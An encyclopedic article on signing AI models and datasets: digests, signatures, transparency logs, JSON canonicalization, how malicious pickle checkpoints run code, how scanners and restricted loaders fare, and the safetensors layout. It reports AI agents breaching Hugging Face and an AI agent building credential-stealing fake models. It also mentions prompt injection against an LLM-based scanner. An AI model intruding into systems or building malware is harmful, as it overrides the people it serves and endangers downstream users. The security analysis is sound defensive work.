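# Signed AI models and datasets, and the safetensors file format

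## Hashes, signatures and the need for fixed bytes

Model signing means attaching a digital signature to a trained AI model's files so that anyone who downloads them can check who released them and whether they have changed since. It developed from code signing, which does the same for ordinary programs, and it also covers training datasets. Most of a model's file size comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A release usually also includes some small text files with settings.

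Three parties handle these files. The producer makes and releases the model or dataset. The hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, stores and serves the files. The consumer downloads and uses them. One company often has more than one role. Google, which helped launch a software library for signing models, describes a typical chain in which one team trains a large general model, a second adapts it to a task, and a third builds the result into an application, with a hub at each handover. The second team is a consumer of the first model and the producer of the next.

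Programmers can inspect a suspicious program's source code, but nobody can read several billion weights and notice that some of them are wrong. A model's users therefore depend on outside evidence that the files are the ones the producer meant to release.

### Where a file can be swapped or altered

Tampering can start before the upload. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a model's training. An outsider with a stolen login can also upload files in the producer's name. In 2023, researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which programs use as passwords. Some Hugging Face account holders can change hundreds of models.

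Once the files are at the hub, a dishonest employee or an intruder could replace them. In July 2026 intruders got into the largest hub, Hugging Face. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the site's dataset-processing code to run the attacker's commands on one of its machines. From there the attacker collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attacker was a system of autonomous AI agents, and OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets. But Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, observes that finding no unauthorized package does not show that the intruder was unable to write one. If the producer has signed the files, a consumer can test them directly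 instead of relying on the hub's own investigation.

Files are also exposed in transit from producer to hub and from hub to consumer. TLS, the encryption that web browsers use, protects both links, but it can't detect that a file was already wrong when the hub sent it. The file may then stay on the consumer's disk for months, perhaps on storage that many people share. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) count that storage among the places an attacker can reach, so they want consumers to verify a model, ideally before every use. Google is less strict and advises checking the signature when the model arrives at a hub, when someone picks it for an application, and when it becomes the starting point of another training run.

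Some attackers upload their own file under a name that resembles a well-known organisation's, instead of altering the real file. A signature helps against this only if the consumer knows which signer to expect.

### Digests, keys and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different digest. Some files must share a digest because there are more possible files than digests, but nobody has a feasible way to find two that do. This property, called collision resistance, also protects against a malicious producer, who could otherwise make two models with the same digest, show reviewers the clean one and ship the other. A related property, preimage resistance,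 means that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest.

A digital signature adds a pair of keys. The producer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a file *m*, the producer computes the digest *h* = H(*m*) and then the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *h*). The consumer receives some file *m′* and the signature *s*, computes H(*m′*), and runs Verify(public key, H(*m′*), *s*). The check succeeds only if H(*m′*) equals *h* and *s* was made with the matching private key.

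Because the signature covers the digest, the size of the file hardly affects the signing step. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed this on a server with 128 virtual processors. For the largest model they tried, Llama-3.1-405B, with 2,276 gigabytes of files, hashing took 1,940.6 seconds and everything else took about 0.6 seconds. Checking a signature added around 6 milliseconds to the hashing time.

All of this depends on the security of the signature algorithm. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) discusses an attack that an AI model found on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can confirm it by running the code, which recovers keys and signs messages. An attacker who recovers a producer's private key can sign anything as that producer, and the consumer's software will accept it.

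The consumer also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a third party called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular identity, such as a web domain or an email address. Authorities make mistakes, and intruders break into them. The 2011 hack of one authority, DigiNotar, led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates authorities issue.

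A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries, but nobody can change or remove one without being detected. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the second version of Certificate Transparency. It explains that an authority can still issue a bad certificate, but the domain's owner, or anyone else, can spot it by watching the log. Signing systems apply the same idea to signatures. A producer who finds a log entry for a release they never made knows that someone has stolen an identity. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, issues a short-lived certificate tied to a login identity and records each signature in a log.

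The public log does not rule out "split-view" attacks, in which different users get different models under the same name, although Google writes that it makes them impossible. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can itself present different views to different clients, and they conclude that clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party. If a producer signs two different models under one name, the log makes both signatures visible, but someone has to check the log to notice them.

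### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows only that the holder of a certain private key signed these bytes and that the bytes have not changed since. A certificate only links the key to a name.

A signature cannot show that a model is safe. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who built a signing tool, write that signing alone gives the user no information about what a model does or how it was produced. If an insider sabotages the training run and the company then signs the result, the signature is still valid. Google says that signing and checking at every step lets each user trust the model, but this assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, describes a case from ordinary software in which attackers planted bad material in a build cache used by the Ultralytics project. The project's legitimate release process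 then built a poisoned package, which the Python Package Index, the main public store of Python software, accepted with valid credentials.

A valid signature also does not show that a file is current. The Update Framework's *Security*, a page from a project that designs secure software updates, lists several attacks that use only genuine files with valid signatures. In a rollback attack, the attacker serves an old version with a known flaw. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving the version the consumer already has, so the consumer never learns of an update. A mix-and-match attack combines files from different releases, such as a model's settings from last year and its weights from this year. The attacker can also supply a different signed file from the one the consumer requested.

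The Update Framework addresses this by signing statements about the collection as well as the files. As Nesbitt explains, one key signs the list of files and their digests, another signs a statement of which version of the list is current, and a third signs a short-lived statement that this version is still the newest. Clients reject any version number lower than one they have already seen, which prevents rollback, and they notice when the short-lived statement expires, which reveals a freeze. Only the third key has to be kept on an online server. A thief who takes it can pass off an old version as current for a while, but cannot add a file or change a digest.

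### Why not just publish a hash?

People new to model signing often object that the producer could simply publish the file's digest. Nesbitt hears a fuller version of this objection from people who run software registries. They ask what a signature adds when the connection is already encrypted, the registry already hashes its packages, and the consumer's lockfile already pins them by recording each package's digest at the first installation.

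Nesbitt concedes that, on most days, a signature adds almost nothing visible to a digest check. But if the digest comes from the same hub as the file, an intruder who replaces the file can also replace the digest so that the two match. A consumer can use a lockfile to check that the bytes have not changed since they were locked, but not that they were the right bytes in the first place, so a lockfile does not protect a first download.

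A consumer who gets the digest over a trustworthy channel, such as from the producer in person, can use it to detect any change to the file as well as with a signature. But each release has a new digest, so the consumer needs that channel again for every release. A public key stays the same across releases, so the consumer only has to establish once which key or identity belongs to the producer. After that, files, digests and signatures can all arrive through a hub that the consumer does not trust.

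Unlike publishing a digest, signing requires a secret. Someone who steals a long-lived private key can forge every future release. The Update Framework's designers therefore assume that keys will sometimes be stolen, and they require signatures from several keys on the most important statements.

Signatures in a public log also help investigators after an attack. In the Ultralytics case, the log did not stop either of the two batches of malicious packages, but it allowed the Python Package Index to establish that the first batch had come from the project's real release process, which pointed investigators to the build cache. The attackers uploaded the second batch with an old access token, and its lack of a signed record of origin was also a clue. A digest alone would not have supported either inference.

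### One content, many byte sequences

Hash functions work on bytes and know nothing of meaning. Before anyone can hash a piece of structured data, a program has to serialize it, that is, turn it into a sequence of bytes. Take two short objects in JSON, a text format for structured data that most programming languages can read:

```
{"a":1,"b":2}
{"b":2,"a":1}
```

The JSON objects `{"a":1,"b":2}` and `{"b":2,"a":1}` are equal in Python, because the order of names carries no meaning in JSON. Both are 13 bytes long, but the bytes are in a different order, so their SHA-256 digests differ and a signature on one fails on the other. Latacora's *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019) points out that every JSON object has infinitely many equal forms, because a writer may also add spaces, spell a character as an escape code, or write the same number in different ways.

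Models' settings files are often JSON, and so is the header of a safetensors file. A program that loads and re-saves such a file may reorder the names without changing any value. The signature check then fails even though nobody has tampered with the file, and users who see enough false alarms learn to ignore them.

The reverse fault, in which different contents produce the same bytes, is worse. Latacora describes the first version of Amazon's scheme for signing requests to its cloud services, which joined names and values without separators. A request to create a widget with the name "xUnsafetrue" and a request to create one with the name "x" and the setting Unsafe=true produced the same string, so a signature on the harmless request was also valid for the dangerous one. A serialization for signing must therefore give different contents different bytes, however it handles equal contents.

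### Canonicalizing the content

One remedy is a canonical serialization, whose rules permit exactly one byte sequence for any content. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines one for JSON. It removes the white space between elements and writes every string and number as JavaScript would, so that `4.50` becomes `4.5` and `2e-3` becomes `0.002`. It also sorts the names within each object, including nested objects, keeps lists in their original order, and encodes the result in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. Both lines above become `{"a":1,"b":2}`, so they have the same digest.

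With canonicalization, signed JSON remains JSON. The signature can sit inside the object as one more property, and programs along the way can reformat the object without invalidating the signature. To verify the signature, the consumer removes it, canonicalizes the rest of the object and hashes the result.

RFC 8785 forbids duplicate names and limits numbers to double precision, a 64-bit format that cannot hold every large integer exactly, so a program has to store integers beyond the exact range as strings. It also writes both zero and minus zero as `0`, although they have different bit patterns in memory. These limits matter little for a settings file, but they would make the scheme unusable for the weights themselves.

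Every implementation must also follow the rules exactly. RFC 8785 sorts names by their codes in UTF-16, the encoding that JavaScript uses internally. Sorting by UTF-8 usually gives the same order, but the order can differ when a name contains an emoji. Some JSON readers convert values as they read, so the string `"055"` becomes `"55"` and signature verification fails. The RFC is informational, not an internet standard, though several open-source implementations exist.

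The security risk is harder to bound. A program has to parse data before it can canonicalize it, so complicated parsing code runs on input that nobody has authenticated yet. The program that checks the signature may also read the data differently from the program that uses it. Latacora's example is a bug that affected nearly every implementation of SAML, a system for logging in to one website with an account from another. SAML messages use XML, another text format, and the usual canonicalization of XML deletes comments. An attacker with an account at an address ending in the attacker's own domain could insert an empty comment in the middle of the address. The signature stayed valid because canonicalization removed the comment before the check. The program that then read the message took only the text before the comment, which was a different person's address, and logged the attacker in as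 that person.

Experience of this kind has led designers away from canonicalization. In-toto, a framework for keeping signed records of how people build software, used a signature format that depended on canonicalization. For security reasons, Google Summer of Code's *in-toto* project set out to replace that format with one that signs the bytes as they are.

### Signing the exact bytes

Latacora prefers to serialize the data in any way, compute the tag over exactly those bytes, and attach the tag outside them. The consumer checks the bytes before parsing them, so this method needs no canonicalizer and no rules about duplicate names or large numbers. The article deals mainly with tags that use one shared secret key, but the same reasoning applies to signatures.

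Signing exact bytes requires that nobody between producer and consumer changes them. If a hub reformats a settings file, or a tool loads the weights and saves them again, the signature fails even if the content is the same, and the new file needs its own signature. The signature also has to be sent separately or in a wrapper with the content. JSON Web Signature, a widely used format, uses a wrapper and encodes the content in base64url, which contains only characters that can be transmitted safely, but ordinary JSON tools cannot read the encoded content directly. Another workaround puts an exact copy of the signed text inside the object, which roughly doubles the object's size.

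These drawbacks are minor for model weights. Few people have a reason to rewrite hundreds of gigabytes of weights between the producer's disk and the consumer's, and a separate signature file adds little to their size. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a published format for signing models, therefore keeps the signature in its own file and leaves the model's files unchanged.

### Merkle trees

A plain hash function reads its input from beginning to end, so a change to any part of a large file means hashing the file again. A Merkle tree splits the work. The data is a row of blocks, each with its own digest; a further digest covers each neighbouring pair, and so on up to a single digest at the top, the root. With four blocks, and the letters that Laurie and colleagues use:

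```
          k
        /   \
       g     h
      / \   / \
     a   b c   d
     |   | |   |
    d0  d1 d2  d3
```

Here *a* to *d* are the digests of blocks d0 to d3, *g* is the digest of *a* and *b* together, *h* is that of *c* and *d*, and *k*, the root, is that of *g* and *h*. If block d2 changes, the producer must recompute *c*, then *h*, then *k*, which is three of the seven digests. The proportion falls as the tree grows. With 1,024 blocks, a change to one block affects 11 of 2,047 digests. Any such change also alters the root, so the old signature no longer matches and the producer has to sign the new root.

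The tree also allows short proofs of membership. To show that d2 belongs under the root *k*, a prover needs to supply only *d* and *g*. The verifier hashes d2 to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *h*, combines *g* with *h*, and compares the result with *k*. Transparency logs use such proofs to show that an entry is in the log without sending the whole log.

RFC 9162 adds a byte 0 in front of each block and a byte 1 in front of each pair of digests before hashing them. Without these markers, an attacker could present the digests *a* and *b*, joined together, as one block of data, and *c* and *d* as another. This false list of two blocks would have the same root as the true list of four.

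Model signing can use a simpler structure than a tree. The library that Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote can cut a large file into one-gigabyte pieces, hash the pieces in parallel, and then hash the list of their digests to get a top digest. For a one-terabyte file, that list holds about a thousand digests, or 32 kilobytes, so recomputing the top digest takes very little time. Hashing the terabyte took 800 seconds on their fastest machine, compared with 4,151 seconds to save the file. The top digest depends on where the cuts fall, so a consumer who hashes the same file straight through, or in pieces of another size, gets a different result. Producer and consumer therefore have to agree on the hashing method as well as the bytes.

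## Pickle checkpoints: files that run code when loaded

A signature over exact bytes works for any file, but how much it protects the consumer depends on what the file can do when opened. For years, most models came as pickle files, which can do almost anything. Pickle is Python's built-in serialization format. A pickle file is a short program that the consumer's computer runs to rebuild the producer's data.

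### How pickle rebuilds an object

The program is a sequence of one-byte instructions called opcodes, some of them followed by an argument. Python's interpreter for them, usually called the pickle machine, runs them in order, with no branches. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) lists three places where the machine keeps its data. Most values go on the stack, a pile that opcodes add to and take from. The metastack lets the machine set part of the stack aside, for example while it collects the items of a list. The memo is a numbered store for values that the program will need again. When the machine reaches the opcode STOP, it returns the value on top of the stack to Python as the finished object.

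Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, print the opcodes of a harmless model, an object of a class named MyNN. Here is a shortened version, without the opcodes that copy values into the memo:

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| SHORT_BINUNICODE `Utils` | pushes a string, the name of a module | `Utils` |
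| SHORT_BINUNICODE `MyNN` | pushes a string, the name of a class | `Utils`, `MyNN` |
| STACK_GLOBAL | takes both strings and imports that class from that module | class MyNN |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | pushes an empty list of arguments | class MyNN, |
| NEWOBJ | creates a blank object of the class | object |
| EMPTY_DICT | pushes an empty dictionary | object, {} |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE `training`, NEWTRUE, SETITEM | adds one entry to the dictionary | object, {training: True} |
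| BUILD | copies the entries into the object | object |
| STOP | returns the object | |

The file contains only the names of the module and the class, so the code for MyNN must already be on the consumer's computer for STACK_GLOBAL to import it.

STACK_GLOBAL can import any class or function that Python can find, including ones that delete files or start other programs. Another opcode, REDUCE, takes a function and its arguments from the stack and calls the function. Pickle needs REDUCE for ordinary objects. A class can define a method called `__reduce__` that returns a function and some arguments, and pickle writes both into the file so that the loader can call the function later. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor class whose function reads the weights from a separate file. The loader would call a function that runs operating-system commands in the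 same way.

Casey and colleagues also print a malicious version of the same model, in which the attacker has put an import and a call before the normal opcodes. The payload runs first, and then the machine rebuilds the model as usual. This payload wipes the disk, but a less obvious one would leave the victim with a working model and no reason to suspect it.

Removing REDUCE from the format would not solve the problem. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several other opcodes that can call code, including NEWOBJ and BUILD, which both appear in the harmless example. BUILD calls an object's restoring method if the object has one. Opcodes that only add entries to lists and dictionaries can be dangerous too, because a pickle can import an object that belongs to the running program and alter it.

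### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

Most models on public hubs come from PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. Its standard saving function, `torch.save`, writes a checkpoint file, usually with the extension `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin`. A modern checkpoint is a zip archive that contains a pickle, `data.pkl`, and stores the tensors' numbers as raw bytes in other entries. For each tensor, the pickle calls a PyTorch function that connects the tensor's name and shape with its raw bytes. Even a checkpoint that holds only weights therefore imports and calls functions when it loads, so a defence cannot simply reject every file that does so.

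A file's name does not reliably show whether it contains a pickle. Casey and colleagues check the first bytes instead. A zip archive starts with the letters PK, and a bare pickle, which older versions of PyTorch wrote, starts with the byte 80 in hexadecimal. Other frameworks pack their pickles in TAR or gzip files. Qin and colleagues examined 1,266 files that had suspicious extensions and no scan result from Hugging Face, and found that 580 did not need pickle.

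### Malicious models on public hubs

Researchers have publicized the dangers of pickle since 2011, and attackers have exploited them on Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues collected 82 malicious pickle files that two earlier scanning projects had found there. Some payloads read sensitive files, while others stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, which lets the attacker type commands on the victim's machine. They write that almost all the malicious models on the site use pickle. One of the earlier projects measured a fivefold rise in the rate of malicious uploads within a year. A few labels in such collections are wrong. Qin and colleagues ran one supposedly malicious file in a sandbox and found it harmless.

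ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from 24 November 2026, in which the security company JFrog found a new Hugging Face account offering a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. The model's files contained a program for stealing credentials, and two of them were malicious pickles, one in PyTorch's older format. An AI agent had built the model and tested it on its own machine, so the first secrets stolen and published were the agent's. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Five hours after the first upload, the account had published a second model, without weights. Pickle scanning missed it because the payload was in ordinary Python files.

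Confirmed malicious pickle files are hard to find among popular models. Qin and colleagues studied repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They inspected by hand all 21 pickle files in these repositories that Hugging Face's scanner had labelled "unsafe", along with 685 that had no scan result, and found nothing malicious. They do not report a similar inspection of the 2,998 files labelled "caution". An obscure upload, or one that imitates a famous name, is probably riskier than a widely used model from its usual address.

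### How many models still ship as pickle

In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues surveyed 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 44.9% of them, and 21% offered nothing else. Of the hundred most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle. Repositories containing pickle files accounted for about 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million two years earlier. But 1.7 billion of these downloads were from repositories that also held a copy in safetensors, a format that stores only data. Many users may therefore never have loaded the pickle file.

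The newer survey, by Qin and colleagues, covers only repositories created in the preceding year. It found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%. The two surveys don't show a fall from 44.9% to 9.3%, because older repositories keep their files and the methods differ. Kellas and colleagues went by file extension, while Qin and colleagues used scan results and checked the rest. Still, the lower figure suggests that most producers of popular new models now avoid pickle. Exceptions include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular pickle file in the survey, from OpenAI, was downloaded 7.2 million times a month.

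Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls safetensors the default format on the hub and mentions work with the PyTorch team to use it inside PyTorch. Pickle files will take longer to disappear. Hugging Face has a tool that offers repository owners a safetensors copy of their model, but Casey and colleagues found that most owners ignore the offer. Those who accept often keep the pickle file for older software. People also reintroduce pickle when they adapt models. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were originally released as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found versions to which someone had added a pickle file of training settings, which can carry a malicious payload even though it is small.

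### Scanners

A pickle scanner reads the opcodes without running them and looks at the names of the functions that the file would import. Some scanners have a denylist of dangerous functions. Others have an allowlist and flag everything that is not on it. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners, and their own scanner DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist, Fickling on an allowlist, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, on both. The last two columns count only the files that each scanner managed to analyse:

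| Scanner | Files analysed | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The miss rates understate the scanners' failures because they exclude malicious files the scanners could not open. ModelScan passed seven of the 92 malicious files as safe and failed to open about nine others, so it caught roughly 76. None of the three older scanners could open seven files that earlier researchers had packed in unusual ways, although the machine-learning frameworks load such files without trouble.

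Kellas and colleagues got a similar result for ModelScan on a different set, where it missed 9 of 84 malicious files. Five of the nine used functions that were not on its denylist, and three fetched their real payload from elsewhere while loading. ModelTracer, which loads each file and monitors what it does, missed 40 of the 84. It flags only four kinds of request to the operating system, which do not include reading or writing files. It is also unsafe to use on a machine that matters, because it has to run the payload to detect it.

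False alarms are also a serious problem. Many harmless YOLO models, which detect objects in images, use the Python function `getattr` to rebuild one of their parts. Attackers use `getattr` too, so a scanner that checks only function names has to flag both or neither. In the survey by Qin and colleagues, a third of the scanned pickle files on Hugging Face were labelled "caution". Users who see that label on so many popular models have little reason to heed it.

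DITTO tries to judge how a file uses a function. It imitates the pickle machine without carrying out the risky steps, keeps only the part of the step record that concerns them, and asks a large language model whether they look like normal loading. In one malicious sample, it cut a record of 258 steps down to two. The results are good, but they come from its designers' own benchmark and depend on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when the small model GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default, but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An attacker could also put instructions to the language model in the file. DITTO withstood the one attempt the researchers describe, but they do not rule out that a more skilful one would succeed.

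Any scanner also has to read a file the same way as the program that loads it. Applegate and Kellas point out that pickle has no official specification. Python includes three programs that read the format: a loader written in Python, a faster loader written in C, and a disassembler that prints the opcodes. PickleScan and ModelScan depend on the disassembler. Applegate and Kellas generated random valid pickles, fed each one to all three programs, and compared the errors and the final contents of the stack and memo. They found 14 discrepancies, four of which would let an attacker get a malicious file past scanners. A discrepancy in how two programs read the same bytes is called a parser differential. Other researchers had already found malicious models on Hugging Face that make a scanner stop with an error while the loader continues.

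### Loaders that refuse most functions

A restricted loader runs the pickle but blocks imports of anything outside an allowlist, rather than trying to recognize malicious files. PyTorch added one as the `weights_only` option in version 1.13 (November 2022) and made it the default in version 2.6 (January 2025). Its allowlist contains the few functions that PyTorch needs to rebuild tensors and simple containers. In the tests by Kellas and colleagues, PyTorch's loader stopped all 84 malicious files. ThreatRoundup reports that the default setting also blocks the two pickles in the fake Llama model.

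The loader also blocked 95 of the 252 harmless models in the same tests, including every YOLO model and every model from flair, a text-analysis library. The rate is lower across the hub as a whole. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 15.4% had at least one file that the loader would refuse, and those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Users can add functions to the allowlist by hand but have to work out for themselves which ones are safe. Some libraries make the decision for the user. For example, flair's loading function turns the restriction off because flair's own models would not load otherwise.

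The restricted loader had a serious flaw. PyTorch's documentation described loading with `weights_only=True` as safe, but the researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could still run commands in that mode. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces Zhou's report. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, dates from 18 April 2025 and gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 for PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a score of 9.8 on an older scale. PyTorch had already fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, the same release that made the restriction the default, so the flaw exposed people who had followed the advice and turned the restriction on themselves.

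PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate allowlist for each model library. It analyzes the library's source code, starting from the model's class. If that class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall allows the function that the method returns. Otherwise it allows the class itself and repeats the process for the types of all its attributes until it finds no new ones. It keeps one list of what a pickle may import and a shorter one of what it may call. When a pickle tries to import something that is not on the import list, the loader substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. It does this because models often contain unneeded records left over from training.

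PickleBall blocked all the malicious files and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, while PyTorch's loader loaded 157. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and loading slowed by less than 3% on average. PickleBall loaded only 15 of 51 recent YOLO models, mostly because the files refer to the same classes under inconsistent names. The lists also allow much more than any one model needs. Models from the sentence_transformers library import 5 functions and classes and call 2 of them, but PickleBall's list for that library allows 1,087 imports and 61 calls. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that chains allowed functions into something harmful, but they don't rule one out.

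Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, apply limits to the whole process instead of the pickle machine. Their tool watches the requests made to the operating system while a program loads, runs or trains a model, and flags those that a model should not need. On the researchers' test sets, which include 77,974 files from Hugging Face, it missed no attacks and raised no false alarms. The tool does not depend on the file format, which is useful because formats other than pickle can also carry attacks. A flaw disclosed early in 2025 in the loader for Keras, another machine-learning library, let files in the supposedly safe `.keras` format run code. Weeks later, some scanners on Hugging Face still did not flag files that exploited it.

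### What a signature on a pickle is worth

A warning in Python's documentation, revised by Daniel Pope, tells programmers to unpickle only data they trust and to consider signing the data with `hmac`, a module that computes a tag from the data and a secret key. The coding guide from OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, explains that even data from a trusted source may have been changed in transit. The `hmac` module suits a company that passes files between its own machines. It does not work for a public release, because the same key makes and checks the tag, so anyone able to check a model's tag could also forge one. Public releases need the public-key signatures described in the previous section.

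When a pickle checkpoint is signed, an intruder at the hub can no longer add a payload unnoticed. But the checkpoint is still a program, so anyone who accepts the signature and loads the file is letting the producer run code on their machine. This requires far more trust than using the producer's plain weights, because a dishonest producer can take over the computer when the file is loaded, rather than just supply a model that gives bad answers. Anyone who steals the producer's signing key can do the same.

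Many people who share models on a hub are strangers to those who use them, and a stranger's signature gives users little reason to trust a model. The account that JFrog caught could have signed its fake Llama model in its own name, and only users who expected the signer to be Meta, which develops Llama, would have noticed the mismatch.

The check also has to come before loading. If a program unpickles a file before verifying it, a payload has already run and can disable the verifier or replace the file with a clean copy. For the same reason, the consumer must be able to read the signature without unpickling anything. TrustedPickle, an old Python module, verifies the origin of the data before unpickling it. A detached signature, which is kept in its own file, makes this order easy to follow. The signature has to cover every pickle that the software will open, including the small file of training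 settings stored next to safetensors weights.

Signing and restricted loading can each help when the other fails. A restricted loader limits what a file can do regardless of who made it, so it helps even if the producer is malicious or has lost a signing key. A signature check rejects files from anyone but the producer, including files that exploit a vulnerability in the loader. For example, PyTorch 2.5.1 was vulnerable to Zhou's attack even with `weights_only` on, but a signature check would have rejected a checkpoint that a third party had altered to exploit it. Scanning combines less well with signing. A reviewer can scan a file and sign a statement that the model with that digest is clean, but if the scanner and the loader read the bytes differently, the statement is wrong even though its signature is valid.

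### Why pickle has no good canonical form

Pickle can encode the same object in many ways, which makes a canonical form hard to define. The format has had six protocol versions, with different opcodes for the same job. Python's documentation guarantees that new releases can read old pickles, so the older encodings all remain valid.

The bytes also depend on whether objects are shared in memory. Suppose one Python list contains two separate copies of the list `[1]`, and another contains the same `[1]` twice. Python treats the two outer lists as equal, but for the second, pickle writes the inner list once and then refers back to it through the memo. Under protocol 4, the first takes 26 bytes and the second 23. As in JSON, the order of a dictionary's entries changes the bytes but not the content. A set of strings can be written in a different order each time the program runs.

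The zip archive around the pickle adds more variation, because archives with identical contents can differ in entry order, compression and padding. PyTorch also names the folder inside the archive after the file, so saving one model under two file names gives two different digests.

Rules could in principle settle all these choices, but somebody would have to write them for a format that has no specification and whose official implementations disagree. A canonicalizer would also have to determine which object a pickle produces, which in general requires running the file before it has been authenticated. Even then, signing a digest of the object would be unsafe. The harmless and malicious files that Casey and colleagues print both end by rebuilding the same model, so the digest would be the same for both, and a producer's signature on the harmless file would also be valid for the malicious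 one. A producer who releases a pickle checkpoint therefore has to sign the exact bytes of the archive.

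## The safetensors format, byte by byte

Safetensors is a data-only format that Hugging Face developed to replace pickle. It is simple enough that a person can write a small file by hand. Its rules remove most of the choices that make pickle files hard to reproduce, but not all, so two files with equal weights can still have different digests.

### Layout

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation of the project's library for the Rust programming language, divides a file into three parts:

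1. Eight bytes give the length of the header, N, as an unsigned integer in little-endian order, which means that the least significant byte comes first.
2. The next N bytes are the header, a JSON object in UTF-8.
3. The rest of the file is the data section, which holds the raw numbers of all the tensors, one tensor after another.

The header has one entry per tensor, keyed by the tensor's name. In each entry, `dtype` gives the number type, such as F32 for 32-bit floating-point numbers or BF16 for a 16-bit type common in language models. `shape` lists the size of each dimension, so a matrix with two rows and three columns has the shape [2,3]. `data_offsets` gives the position where the tensor's data begins and the position just after its last byte. Both positions are measured from the start of the data section, not the file, so the header can change length without changing the offsets.

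### A file of 72 bytes

Suppose a model has a single tensor called "a", which holds the 32-bit numbers 1.0 and 2.0. Written without spaces, its header is 54 characters long:

```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}
```

In version 0.7.0 of the safetensors library, the writing function in the main source file, *tensor.rs*, pads the header with spaces until its length is a multiple of 8. Here it adds two, so N is 56, or 38 in hexadecimal.

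| Position in the file | Bytes in hexadecimal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `38 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | N = 56 |
| 8–61 | `7b 22 61 22 3a` … `7d 7d` | the header's 54 characters |
| 62–63 | `20 20` | two spaces |
| 64–67 | `00 00 80 3f` | 1.0 |
| 68–71 | `00 00 00 40` | 2.0 |

The file is 8 + 56 + 8 = 72 bytes long. To load it, a program reads the first eight bytes, then parses the next 56 as JSON, which gives the location of "a" as the first eight bytes of the data section. The program then copies those bytes into memory or uses them where they are on the disk.

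The padding is there for speed. Processors handle a number best when its position is a multiple of its size. The data section starts at position 8 + N, so a header length divisible by 8 makes it start at a multiple of 8. The library also writes tensors with wide numbers before those with narrow ones, which keeps the later tensors aligned too. Not every program that writes the format pads the header. In *model.safetensors file's tensors are all odd aligned causing performance issues*, iankronquist examined a published model with an unpadded header of 38,613 bytes. Its 16-bit numbers therefore start at byte 38,621, an odd position, which can slow down programs that use the file in place.

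### The rules and the reasons for them

Eight bytes can encode a header length of more than 18 billion gigabytes, but Hugging Face limits the header to 100 MB so that a malicious file cannot tie up a computer with enormous JSON. The limit is generous, since the header takes up only about 0.001% of the 3.6-gigabyte model file that iankronquist examined.

The header must begin with an opening brace and may end with spaces. safetensors 0.7.0 does not enforce the opening brace. The check is in the source code but disabled, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0. *Update safetensors requirement from ~=0.7.0 to ~=0.8.0*, by the update bot dependabot (2026), reproduces the release notes of the next version, whose loader explicitly accepts white space before the brace. The developers want to keep the option of aligning the data to memory pages, the blocks in which an operating system manages memory.

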